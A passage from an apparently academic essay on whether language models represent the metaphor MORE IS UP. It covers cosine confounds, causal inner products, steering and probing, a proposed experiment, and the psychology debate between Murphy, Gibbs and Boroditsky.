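Other evidence compares models' answers with people's, without looking inside the models. In *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, Wicke and Wachowiak (2024) repeated three psychology experiments on image schemas, simple patterns such as balance, support or verticality that people are thought to learn from bodily experience. The models they tested are now old, so the results are mainly useful as history.

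In one of the original experiments, 27 students rated how strongly 32 phrases containing "stand" relate to verticality, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.69. The correlation was 0.53 for an instruction-tuned GPT-3, 0.41 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and a statistically insignificant 0.26 for the 13-billion-parameter version. GPT-4's correlation was 0.70 when "stand" was replaced with a synonym, as in "pass the test of time," so its ratings did not depend on the word "stand" alone.

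One of GPT-4's worst errors involved a quantity. The students rated "the barometer stands at 30 inches" 4.71 for verticality on average, while GPT-4 rated it 1. The phrase illustrates the supposed origin of MORE IS UP well, because higher pressure pushes the mercury further up the tube. But one phrase is weak evidence, and the model rated each phrase separately while the students could compare them.

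In another experiment, people matched 30 verbs, such as "lifted" and "obeyed," with arrows pointing up, down, left or right. When the models chose among the words for these directions, their tendency to choose a vertical one correlated with people's at 0.54 to 0.72. GPT-4's correlation was 0.83 when the options were arrow symbols. The correlation was 0.56 for a version of GPT-4 given the original pictures, and two open models that took images showed none.

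In these figures, up and down count as the same answer. Wicke and Wachowiak first analyzed all four directions separately but found no clear relationship, which they attributed to the difficulty of describing in text who was acting on whom. The experiment therefore shows that models' judgments of which verbs are vertical resemble people's, but not whether models associate "more" or "better" with up rather than down.

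### "Unemployment rose"

These results make it likely that the directions for "up" and "more" overlap somewhat, with a positive cosine between them. Models represent the size of numbers in an orderly way, and scales that people associate with each other tend to have similar directions, which affects the models' answers. Some overlap would also fit with how often English speakers describe quantities in terms of height.

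Goodness could produce that cosine by itself. Suppose activations had three coordinates, for height, quantity and goodness, and the axes came out as

$$u=(0.8,\,0,\,0.6),\qquad m=(0,\,0.8,\,0.6),\qquad g=(0,\,0,\,1)$$

for "up," "more" and "good." The cosine between "up" and "more" is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, although height and quantity have nothing in common here except that both axes lean toward "good." Removing the part of each axis that lies along $g$ leaves a cosine of

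$$\frac{c_{um}-c_{ug}\,c_{mg}}{\sqrt{(1-c_{ug}^2)(1-c_{mg}^2)}}=\frac{0.36-0.6\times0.6}{0.64}=0$$

where $c_{um}$ is the cosine between $u$ and $m$, and so on. The danger is real because the main dimension of the scales in Kozlowski and Boutyline's study, as in the earlier one, ran from bad to good.

Ordinary examples do not help distinguish MORE IS UP from GOOD IS UP, because people often want more of the things they describe as rising. In the financial news that Gerow and Keane studied, for example, a rising share price is both an increase and good news. They suggested that GOOD IS UP might underlie a family of such metaphors, including MORE IS UP.

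"Unemployment rose" is different, because it describes more of something bad. "Rose" is itself a word for height, however, so a fair test would use "increased" and check where the sentence falls on an axis built from literal heights. The two metaphors then make opposite predictions:

| Sentence | If MORE IS UP | If GOOD IS UP |
|---|---|---|
| Wages increased | higher | higher |
| Wages decreased | lower | lower |
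| Unemployment increased | higher | lower |
| Unemployment decreased | lower | higher |

A study that used only wages, profits and share prices could not tell the two apart, however many sentences it had.

The GOOD IS UP column also covers the broader possibility that "up" is just one more word at the positive end of a general axis. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has such an axis. They asked the model to support or oppose 175 statements on topics such as abortion, and took the direction along which its activations varied most. Words' positions along this direction correlated at 0.964 with their positions along a separate valence direction. For true and false statements about the order of letters, the correlation with a separate truth direction was 0.995. Steering along the axis changed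 the model's choice between "correct" and "incorrect," but not between "apple" and "banana."

The correlation of 0.995 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statements form two groups, true and false, and any two directions that separate the groups cleanly will correlate strongly. The model also has to approve or reject something in every task, so the axis may partly encode the answer the model is about to give. Still, if "good" and "true" share a direction, "up" and "more" might lie near its positive end for reasons unrelated to height.

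Sentences about unemployment can separate MORE IS UP from this general pole, but they cannot separate GOOD IS UP from it, because an increase in unemployment is bad on either account. Separating GOOD IS UP would require comparing the height axis with positive scales that English speakers do not usually describe in terms of height, such as clean–dirty.

"Up" may also be linked to power, since people speak of being on top of a situation or under someone's control. In the word vectors that *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* analyzed, the positions of 27 emotions on a scale of dominance, or felt control, correlated with their valence at 0.96. With data like these, a link between "up" and control would look almost the same as a link between "up" and good. The axes can still be distinct. In the small Qwen model behind the robot's face, no two of the axes for valence, arousal and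 dominance had an absolute cosine above 0.2.

Some uses of "up" do not mean good, powerful or more. Alberts discusses Lakoff and Johnson's example UNKNOWN IS UP, as in "it's up in the air," which they trace to the experience that an object is easier to examine on the ground than overhead. A model that treated "up" only as a synonym for "good" would place an unsettled question lower than a settled one. Lakoff and Johnson gave priority to MORE IS UP, so a model that had learned the metaphors as they describe them should place "unemployment increased" above "unemployment decreased," even though its valence direction ranks them in the opposite order.

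## Other explanations for the measurements

If a researcher found a cosine of 0.3 between the height and quantity axes in a language model, it could be because both axes point partly toward "good," but it could also be for reasons unrelated to goodness or metaphor. Most of these other explanations also apply to existing results, such as the match between war and argument.

### One word with two senses

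"High" means far from the ground in "a high shelf" and large in "a high number." An axis built from "high" and "low" may therefore point partly toward quantity just because these words have both meanings.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents height and the second represents quantity. If the vector for "high" is the average of its height sense, (1, 0), and its quantity sense, (0, 1), it is (0.5, 0.5). Likewise, "low" is (−0.5, −0.5). The axis from "low" to "high" is then (1, 1), and the axis from "few," at (0, −1), to "many," at (0, 1), is (0, 2). The cosine between these two axes is 0.71, even though the height and quantity coordinates are at right angles.

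*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) makes a similar point about word pairs in general, which is that the two words can differ in several ways at once. The change from "king" to "queen" could be from male to female, from words starting with "k" to words starting with "q", or from one playing card to the next lower one. "High" and "low" are at least as ambiguous, since they also describe pitch, rank and mood.

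Cowley and colleagues used only literal text for the source domains, but this does not solve the problem, because their instructions required each text to contain the concept's own word. A scene about an armed assault had to include "attack," which is also an ordinary word for criticism. "Defend," "retreat," "demolish" and "shoot down" have similar second senses, as do "swallow," "digest" and "stale" on the food list. The word is a small part of a text of up to 70 words, but the activations of later words can carry information from it.

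If the vector for "digest" contains a trace of "comprehend," and the vector for "swallow" contains a trace of "accept," the food concepts will be arranged somewhat like the idea concepts. Shuffling the pairs does not control for this, because each food word's vector contains a trace of its correct partner.

A better control would describe each concept without naming it. The text for "attack" could describe soldiers climbing a wall under fire, and the text for "digest" a stomach breaking down bread. If the two domains still matched, the second sense of a word in the text could not explain the match. If the match disappeared, the researchers would need to check that the new vectors still steered the model toward attacks and digestion, since poor vectors would also weaken the match.

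Lakoff counted word senses as evidence for conceptual metaphors, so he would not treat them only as a confound. Controlling for them tests whether a model links the domains beyond the senses of individual words.

### The choice of geometry

A cosine depends on the coordinates, and training does not determine which coordinates are the right ones. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the way a model computes the probability of the next word $y$ after a context $x$:

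$$P(y\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\right)$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation for the context and $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector for the word. Multiplying every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$ leaves every probability unchanged. But it can greatly change the cosine between two output vectors, so there is no obvious reason for ordinary cosines to reflect meaning.

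Park and colleagues therefore propose a rule for choosing a geometry. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Language and gender are an example, since English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine." Their rule is to replace the dot product with a causal inner product, which makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

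To estimate one, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable one. With one further choice, this gives

$$\langle a,b\rangle_C=a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}b$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much they vary along each direction. The inverse gives less weight to directions along which words vary a lot.

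For example, suppose the vocabulary has a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no covariance. If "up" is (3, 1) and "more" is (3, −1), their ordinary cosine is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8, but their causal inner product is 9/9 − 1/1, or 0. The cosine is high only because both vectors have a large first coordinate, where most words differ widely.

The formula does solve the problem of coordinates. A change of coordinates turns $a$ into $Aa$, $b$ into $Ab$ and $\Sigma$ into $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, and the matrices cancel:

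$$(Aa)^{\top}(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}(Ab)=a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}b$$

Park and colleagues compared the directions for 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb forms. They also used these directions to steer the model. For example, adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not affect the choice between "King" and "king."

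The formula is less helpful for MORE IS UP. The definition of a causal inner product leaves one free number for each dimension, and the researchers set them all to 1 without a principled reason. They also did not address the intermediate layers, where most of the metaphor studies measured activations.

A more basic problem is that height and quantity can vary independently, since a high shelf can hold few books. If that makes them causally separable, a causal inner product makes them perpendicular by definition, and a cosine of zero would not be evidence against MORE IS UP. (It is unclear whether they qualify, because the formal definition needs an output word for each combination, and English has no such set for height and quantity.)

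Perpendicular directions may not mean much. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicularity reported in this line of work appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. In Yao and colleagues' summary of the argument, directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and dividing out the covariance can make them more so. Such a transformation also weakened the match with human ratings in Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline's study, so it would be risky to rely on the original or the transformed geometry alone. A high cosine is better evidence if it appears in both.

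Whether a cosine is informative also depends on where it is measured. Yao and colleagues accept cosines in the residual stream but object to cosines among an attention head's queries or keys, the vectors whose dot products determine where the head attends. Multiplying the queries by one matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the attention scores unchanged but can alter the cosine between two keys. Researchers looking for a head that links "surrender" to "concede" should therefore report attention scores.

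### Crowded directions

In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.021, and about 95 percent are below 0.034.

But activations do not spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions. At layer 10, the nine importance vectors that Cowley and colleagues computed had an average cosine of 0.90 with each other, and the nine size vectors had an average of 0.56. The moves also do not behave like random directions. The 95th percentile for shuffled pairings of size and importance is 0.120, more than three times the 0.034 for a single pair of random directions, even though the shuffled figure is based on averages, which usually vary less than single values.

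A rough correction replaces the number of dimensions with an effective number:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal direction. If all 2,304 variances are equal, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 2,304. If ten directions share half the variance equally and the other 2,294 share the rest, it is only about 40. Cosines between vectors drawn from this distribution have a spread of roughly $1/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.16, nearly eight times as large. A cosine of 0.1 would then be unremarkable.

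A researcher can avoid the approximation by using real vectors as the baseline. To test whether pairs such as "king" and "queen" lined up with a shared direction, Park and colleagues compared them with 100,000 differences between randomly chosen words. These differences are a more realistic baseline than random directions, but most random word pairs are not opposites on a scale, so other scales are a better comparison.

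### Reading and steering

Researchers can find a direction by reading a concept from activations or by changing the model's output, and the two methods can give different answers. Consider an activation that combines quantity $q$, height $z$ and the length of the text $\ell$:

$$h=q\,(1,0,0)+z\,(0,1,0)+\ell\,(1,1,1)$$

Adding the steering vector (1, 0, 0) to an activation raises only quantity, and adding the perpendicular vector (0, 1, 0) raises only height. A probe for quantity, however, has to cancel the effect of length, so its weights are (1, 0, −1). The height probe has to do the same, so its weights are (0, 1, −1). The two probes have a cosine of 0.5 because they both cancel length, even though moving an activation along the height vector does not change quantity.

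Real probes can have the same problem. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to use signs of gender. Nguyen and Leng cite an earlier study of truthfulness in which probe directions steered a model significantly worse than differences between activations did. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that a logistic probe's direction for metaphor had almost no effect in Llama.

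A probe that works well on one dataset may also work poorly on another. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting hallucinations (false statements) from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On one dataset, a logistic probe at the best single layer was 92.8 percent accurate, slightly better than a nonlinear method at 91.6 percent. When they transferred the directions from question answering to a more general set of texts, the logistic probe scored 71.0 percent and the nonlinear method 82.0 percent. Their full detector can combine several directions from every layer, whereas they steer the model by adding one vector per layer.

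Steering has its own ambiguity, because different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the effect of a small push on the model's output scores $o$ as

$$o\approx o_0+\alpha Jv$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activation. If $Jv_0=0$, adding $v_0$ to the steering vector changes nothing in the output.

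This affects any comparison of steering vectors. Suppose the "up" vector is (1, 0, 0), the "more" vector is (0, 1, 0), and later layers ignore the third coordinate. Then (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) steer the model the same way as the original vectors, but their cosine is 0.8 instead of 0. However, the matrix $J$ depends on the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

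Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they compared a difference-of-means vector with the direction of greatest variance in the same activations. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the texts steered with them differed little on average. The largest difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

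That result could also mean that neither vector had an effect, since two such vectors would produce similar texts. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, but the results differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, as expected if neither vector did much. In another test, the researchers added random perpendicular vectors of length one to the steering vector and again found little difference. If the steering vector was much longer than one, these additions barely changed its direction.

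Successfully steering a model with an "up" vector shows that the vector affects the output, but not that it is the model's only direction for height. A study should report how much each vector changes the output compared with unsteered text, and should repeat the comparison with vectors from more than one method.

### Scales that bend

The usual test of a shared axis assumes that each scale is a straight line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that need more than one dimension, including circles for the days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles in calculations that wrap around, like finding the day four days after Friday.

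Height and quantity do not wrap around, but they could still lie on curves, as Cowley and colleagues suspect temperature does. An axis from the lowest word to the highest would then miss the bend. The angles between the planes that contain the two curves would show whether the planes match, but not whether the words are in the same order. If "low," "middle" and "high" are at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), while "few," "some" and "many" are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the planes are identical, but "many" is in the same place as "low," so the model encodes LESS IS UP.

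A better test is to fit a probe for height on examples of height, apply it to quantity words, and check whether its outputs for "few," "some" and "many" are in that order. The probe can be nonlinear if height is encoded along a curve.

Context can also make a curve look more filled in than it is. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reexamines the weekday circle using ordinary web text. An activation between the points for two weekdays might represent a time between them, or the surrounding text might have shifted it there. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers took excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the seven weekdays. They used 16,879 excerpts to find the weekday subspace and analyzed another 32,799. A study of height could use the same design by keeping a sentence fixed and changing only the words that describe how high something is.

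### A proposed test of MORE IS UP

The controls can be combined in one experiment. The following design is a proposal, and the numbers in it are illustrative.

The first step is to build height and quantity axes from words that have only one of the two senses. The height axis could use pairs of places, such as a treetop and tree roots or an attic and a cellar. The quantity axis could use pairs of phrases, such as "dozens of" and "a couple of." The two members of a pair should appear in otherwise identical sentences. A second set of axes would use "high," "low," "rise" and "fall," which have both senses. The difference between the sets would estimate how much the double senses contribute.

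Each set also has to be balanced for valence, so that an increase is good in half of the pairs and bad in the other half.

| | An increase is good | An increase is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A nest is in the treetop instead of among the roots, safe from a cat | A lost ball is on the roof instead of the lawn |
| Quantity | A newcomer has dozens of friends instead of a couple | A bedroom has dozens of mosquitoes instead of a couple |

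Averaging the differences across each row cancels the change in goodness if that change is equally strong in both cells. A valence probe could test whether it is.

The researcher would compute the axes from half of the examples and use the other half to test whether larger quantities fall higher on the height axis than smaller ones. The researcher should choose the layer and steering strength using a separate set of examples, so that they cannot be picked to give the most favorable result.

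A permutation test could shuffle which member of each quantity pair counts as "more" to detect a consistent overlap between the quantity and height axes. But if the quantity axis happens to point slightly toward height, nearly every pair will differ in that direction and the p-value will be tiny. The study therefore also needs control scales that English speakers do not normally use for quantity, such as wet–dry and sour–sweet, balanced for valence in the same way. With 39 control scales, height would have only a 1 in 40 chance of showing the largest overlap if it were no different from the others.

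The next test is steering. The researcher gives the model a neutral sentence, such as "There are some letters in the drawer," pushes the activation at "letters" along the height axis, and asks whether there are many or few. The reverse test pushes along the quantity axis and asks whether the drawer is near the top or the bottom of the cabinet. The model should answer with arbitrary labels, such as A or B, whose meanings are swapped in half of the trials, so that the push does not just favor a word like "many." Stacks and liquids are unsuitable because a larger amount reaches higher, and the model could infer height or quantity from the other using general knowledge.

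Steering experiments should measure the change in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rather than in probability. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but it raises 95 percent only to 98. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add up in log-odds, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a small change in steering strength can produce a sudden change in behavior. Testing several strengths in both directions would show whether the effect is steady.

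Let $E_{hq}$ be the change in the quantity answer per unit of push along height, and define $E_{qh}$, $E_{hh}$ and $E_{qq}$ in the same way. If both cross-effects are positive and each push works on its own scale, a useful summary is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{E_{hq}\,E_{qh}}{E_{hh}\,E_{qq}}}$$

With cross-effects of 0.4 and 0.2 and own effects of 2 and 1, $s$ is 0.2. In the simplest case, where the model reads each scale along the same direction that steers it, $s$ equals the cosine between the two axes. Unlike the cosine, $s$ does not depend on the coordinates. It also stays the same if one push is stronger or one question is more sensitive than the other.

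Conceptual metaphor theory holds that the link runs mainly from height to quantity, but the formula does not test this. $E_{hq}$ might be larger than $E_{qh}$ only because height steers more strongly in general or because the quantity question is easier to influence. The control scales help check for both, since they show how much each push affects unrelated questions and how much each question responds to unrelated pushes.

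| Result | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Overlap with "high" and "rise" only | The words have two senses |
| Overlap no greater than for the control scales | Crowded directions or a general axis |
| Overlap before balancing for valence but not after | Both scales lean toward "good" |
| Unusually large cosine, but no steering effect across scales | Similar geometry that the model does not use in these answers |
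| Steering effect in both directions, greater than for the control scales | A shared axis for height and quantity |
| The same, but stronger from height to quantity after correction | A shared axis with the direction that MORE IS UP predicts |
| Steering effect across scales with a cosine near zero | A connection in later layers that the cosine missed |

A model with neither an overlap nor a steering effect could still have a linear map between the scales or a matching arrangement. Testing for those would require more than two levels of each scale, such as six floors of a building and six crowd sizes, with some levels held out when fitting the map.

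## Whether a geometric link would be a conceptual metaphor

Suppose a careful experiment on the metaphor MORE IS UP found that a model's height and quantity axes overlap, that neither valence nor double word senses can explain the overlap, and that shifting a word's representation up the height axis makes the model judge that the word means a larger quantity. This would show that the model encodes a correspondence between height and quantity. Lakoff and Johnson make a stronger claim about people, that they understand quantity through height. Most of the reasons to doubt that a model does the same come from a long dispute over whether people do.

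### Similar structure without metaphor

In 1996, the psychologist Gregory Murphy argued in the journal *Cognition* that two domains can have similar structures without anyone understanding one through the other. Wars and arguments, for example, both have opposing sides that respond to each other's moves. People might understand each directly, notice the similarity, and use the vocabulary of war to talk about arguments. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs defended conceptual metaphor theory the same year, and Murphy answered him in 1997. Nabeshima (鍋島, 2005), who defends the theory, quotes all three papers at length in a Japanese account of the exchange, *Cognition誌上におけるメタファー論争の顛末(1)*.

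Murphy distinguished two versions of the theory. In the strong version, a person's concept of argument is a set of links to the concept of war. He objected that people would then believe arguers wear uniforms and the loser pays reparations. In the weak version, people have a separate concept of argument, with arguers and claims in place of combatants and positions, but the metaphor has influenced its structure.

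Lakoff had already tried to exclude the uniforms with his invariance principle, under which a mapping carries over only what is consistent with the target's own structure. Murphy replied that the target would need enough structure of its own to rule out every false inference, which would leave little for the metaphor to add.

Murphy also had an explanation for MORE IS UP. In "Inflation is rising," he argued, "rise" has a second sense that resembles the physical one, because in both cases something's value on some dimension increases. A listener who knows that inflation cannot move through space can work out the meaning from that similarity. According to *The Murphy/Gibbs debate* (2011), a short summary on an academic blog, Murphy thought that calling such sentences metaphorical was an assumption of the theory, not evidence for it. The summary adds that he had no clear test of his own for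 what counts as a metaphor.

Murphy's account would predict a matching arrangement. A model that represented wars and arguments separately, but both accurately, could produce one. Cowley and colleagues found matching arrangements for metaphors and also for water and temperature, which is not a metaphor.

A shared axis would be harder to explain this way, but Murphy's account could still allow for it. If "rise" means an increase on some dimension, a model might have one abstract direction for increase and use it for height, quantity and loudness. Height would then be one example of the abstract scale and would have no special role in how the model represents quantity.

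Boroditsky (2000), in *Metaphoric structuring*, replied that Murphy's account gives metaphorical language no causal role in shaping abstract concepts. Researchers could test whether it has such a role by training two small language models, an experiment they could not run on children. They could train one model on text without metaphorical uses of height words, and the other on text that lacks an equal number of literal sentences about prices, amounts and rates. If the link between height and quantity were weaker in the first model, metaphorical language would have helped to create it, as the weak version claims. If the link were equally strong in both, Murphy's account would be more plausible.

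Murphy also objected that one target often has several incompatible sources. For example, the lovers share a destination in LOVE IS A JOURNEY, but when people describe love as an exchange of valuable goods, the lovers are traders who each want the better end of the bargain. Gibbs answered that concepts are temporary representations that depend on context, so they do not have to fit together. Murphy called this Gibbs's strongest point, though he still doubted that radically different metaphors could structure the same concept.

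Gibbs's answer fits language models well, because their activations also depend on context. "Love" could have one activation in a passage about a couple at a crossroads and another in a passage about what each partner gets out of the marriage. A vector averaged over many texts would mix the two.

### From source to target

People describe love as a journey but hardly ever describe a journey as love, and Gibbs thought that structural similarity could not explain this asymmetry. Murphy proposed that people want to talk about love more than about journeys. Boroditsky found this explanation hard to extend to IDEAS ARE FOOD, since most households surely talk more about food than about mental representation.

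The geometric measurements have no such asymmetry. A cosine and a rank correlation between two tables of moves both stay the same when source and target are swapped. A linear map goes from source to target, but if its matrix has an inverse, the inverse maps target to source equally well.

Boroditsky looked for a one-way influence between space and time in people. Her main test question was which day a meeting is on if "Next Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward two days." People who picture themselves traveling through time tend to say Friday, while people who picture events coming toward them tend to say Monday.

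In one experiment, 302 Stanford students answered a few preliminary questions and then an ambiguous one. Some of the preliminary questions were about pictures, either of a person moving past objects or of moving objects. Others were about days of the week, worded from one of the same two perspectives. The table gives the percentage of students whose answer to the ambiguous question matched the perspective in the preliminary ones, which would be 50 percent by chance.

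| Preliminary questions | Ambiguous question about space | Ambiguous question about time |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| Time | 47.2% | 69.7% |

Thinking about space influenced answers about time, but thinking about time did not influence answers about space. The questions about time did affect later answers about time, and the pictures did affect answers to the ambiguous question about space, so the missing effect can't be explained simply by time questions that had no influence or a space question whose answers couldn't be shifted.

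A second experiment measured response times in 53 students. They answered questions about time 129 milliseconds faster after spatial questions with a matching perspective than after mismatched ones. Questions about time had no significant effect on how fast they answered spatial questions.

This also gave Boroditsky some evidence against an abstract schema that belongs to neither domain. If space influenced time only because it was more strongly connected to such a schema, spatial questions should have helped people answer questions about time more than other questions about time did. The benefits were almost identical, at 129 and 130 milliseconds.

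The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than it first appears. The paper reports a chi-squared value of 8.02 for the difference between 63.9 and 47.2 percent, but the calculation seems to treat 47.2 percent as exact rather than as an estimate from 72 people. A standard comparison of the two groups gives a value of about 4.05 and a p-value of about .04. The corresponding test on response times also has a p-value of about .04.

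Boroditsky concluded that people can use spatial thinking to reason about time but do not need it. On her account, people who use a mapping often enough store the result in the target domain and no longer have to consult the source domain.

A similar test for a model would intervene on each domain in turn. Suppose that $z$ and $q$ are an activation's positions on perpendicular axes for height and quantity, and that later layers compute the model's judgments of the two as

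$$\hat z=z,\qquad \hat q=q+0.5z$$

Raising $z$ by 1 raises the judged quantity by 0.5, while raising $q$ does not change the judged height. The source therefore influences the target but not the reverse, even though the cosine between the axes is zero.

Removing height is a better test of whether a model understands quantity through height than pushing along the height axis. If a researcher sets $z$ to zero, the judged quantity is still $q$, so this model uses height to judge quantity but can still judge quantity without it. Under Murphy's strong version, there would be no separate $q$ and the formula would be $\hat q=0.5z$, so removing height would destroy the model's ability to judge quantity.

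Even a one-way effect could come from ordinary patterns in text, since writers use height words for quantities ("soaring prices") much more often than quantity words for heights. The one-way pattern in language also has exceptions. Boroditsky mentions that blind people commonly use time to describe space, by giving locations as positions on a clock face with 12 o'clock straight ahead.

### Inferring concepts from language

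McGlone (2007), in *What is the explanatory value of a conceptual metaphor?*, accuses conceptual metaphor theorists of circular reasoning. Their evidence that people think of theories as buildings is that people use words for buildings to talk about theories, which is also what the mental metaphor is supposed to explain. Like Murphy, he compares this to Benjamin Lee Whorf's claim that Inuit speakers think about snow differently from English speakers. Whorf's only evidence was that Inuit speakers supposedly had more words for snow.

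McGlone proposes a test in which researchers would find two cultures that describe the same concept with different metaphors, and then show that their members reason differently about that concept in a task without words.

The circularity is worse with a language model because it is trained to predict text. It has to reproduce patterns such as "prices soared," so its activations may relate height to quantity only because the text does. A link in the model would therefore not be independent evidence that people think of quantity in terms of height. Hoover's corpus counts suggest one check. If the strength of the link across many metaphors depended only on how often each one occurs in text, patterns in the text would be enough to explain it.

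The objection is weaker against claims about the model itself. A model might write the same sentences whether it represents the two uses of "rose" separately or together. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by measuring activations and running interventions. These methods provide evidence about how the model produces language, whereas Lakoff and Johnson had only the language itself.

Researchers could also test the model with an invented word that its training text never contained, such as "dalp." They could use the word in sentences about kites and top shelves, then ask what a dalp price is. "Dalp" has no established second meaning, so an answer of "expensive" would show that the model extends the link to new words. But the model might do this by translating "dalp" into "high" and using the second meaning of "high." To help determine whether height itself contributed to the answer,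 researchers could build the height axis from examples without "high" and repeat the test with that axis removed.

Interpreting the outputs has a related danger. McGlone describes a 1995 experiment by Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly, who taught people the old British idiom "the goose hangs high" in stories that suggested either success or failure. People who learned one meaning doubted that anyone could take the phrase to mean the opposite, apparently because they had found a metaphor that made their own meaning seem natural.

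A researcher who reads a steered model's output can do the same. When Llama generated the explanation that icy pavement was unfriendly, AFFECTION IS WARMTH seemed the obvious reason. If the output had been "dangerous" or "dishonest," another familiar metaphor might have seemed just as obvious. Writing down the expected answers before steering the model would guard against this.

### What a model can inherit from text

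Lakoff and Johnson wrote in 1980 that no metaphor can be understood, or even adequately represented, apart from its basis in experience. Gibbs made the same point using the example of anger, which English speakers describe as a hot fluid in a container. He traced this metaphor to people's experience of being inside rooms and bathtubs, and of having bodies that fill with fluids and heat up. If a conceptual metaphor must originate in such experience, a model trained only on text cannot have one, whatever its geometry.

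But people do not always have more bodily experience of the source domain than of the target. Murphy, drawing on work by Andrew Ortony, pointed out that children know anger long before they know about fluids under pressure, and arguments long before wars. Children can also see that one plate has more cookies than another. By contrast, Casasanto (2010) notes in *Space for Thinking* that people cannot see or touch time, although they talk as if they could. People may therefore need height less to understand quantity than they need space to understand time.

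There is also evidence that language can establish a mapping. Boroditsky argues that people learn from experience that time runs in one direction, but learn from metaphors whether it runs horizontally or vertically. In her study, English speakers briefly trained to talk about time with vertical metaphors gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of Mandarin speakers, whose language already has such metaphors.

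This supports the idea that a language model could inherit a mapping from the people who wrote its training text. But Boroditsky's participants already knew up and down from living with gravity, and language gave them only the connection to time. A text-only model has to learn the source domain from text as well, and the training experiment did not test whether that is possible.

Studying people who have been blind from birth would not settle whether language is enough to understand MORE IS UP. They have never seen a water level rise, but they can feel a stack of plates grow taller and can tell which way is up. If they understood the metaphor just as sighted people do, it would show only that sight is unnecessary.

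Left-handed people are more informative because English associates good with right, as in "the right answer," but they favor their left hand. In experiments published in 2009, Daniel Casasanto found that right-handers tended to associate good things with the right side and left-handers with the left. The left-handers had heard the same idioms as everyone else, so their association more likely came from using their hands.

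A text-only model can learn the association from the idioms, and it can learn from written descriptions that left-handers differ, but it has no dominant hand from which to form its own association. Its associations may therefore differ from people's wherever experience and language diverge. For MORE IS UP, experience and language agree for nearly everyone, so their contributions are very hard to separate in people.

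### The dispute in psychology

In one of the better-known experiments on a vertical metaphor, Boroditsky compared English speakers, who mostly use horizontal terms for time, with Mandarin speakers, who use both horizontal and vertical ones. Both groups judged English sentences such as "March comes earlier than April" after looking at vertical or horizontal arrangements. The Mandarin speakers were faster after vertical arrangements and the English speakers after horizontal ones, although all the Mandarin speakers had at least ten years' experience with English.

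This goes beyond the first step of McGlone's test, but the task used sentences, so it does not meet his requirement for reasoning without words. In 2007, two papers, one by Jenn-Yeu Chen and the other by David January and Edward Kako, also reported that the findings could not be replicated. Boroditsky and two colleagues responded a few years later with a review of the evidence on both sides and a new experiment, in which Mandarin speakers were again more likely than English speakers to think of time vertically.

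Other evidence for bodily metaphors has had similar problems. Early experiments reported that people who held a warm cup judged others to be warmer, as AFFECTION IS WARMTH would suggest. In their encyclopedia entry *Metaphor*, Flusberg and Matlock (2026) report that a number of studies have failed to replicate this kind of effect, and describe the role of the body in metaphorical thought as an open question. They are more favorable to the theory as a whole, and cite a large body of work on behavior, gesture and different languages as evidence that the mappings reflect how people think. Nearly two decades earlier, McGlone concluded that the theory had fared badly as an account of both concepts and how people understand figurative language.

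Flusberg and Matlock also describe a theory called the career of metaphor, which holds that people understand a new metaphor by comparing its two domains but process a familiar one more directly, as a statement about what category something belongs to. A person who reads that prices rose might therefore never think of height, and a model that treated the sentence as a plain statement about an increase would be doing roughly what people do. An unfamiliar expression, such as "a price that needs a ladder", would then be a better place to look for an active link to height.

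### Correspondence and understanding

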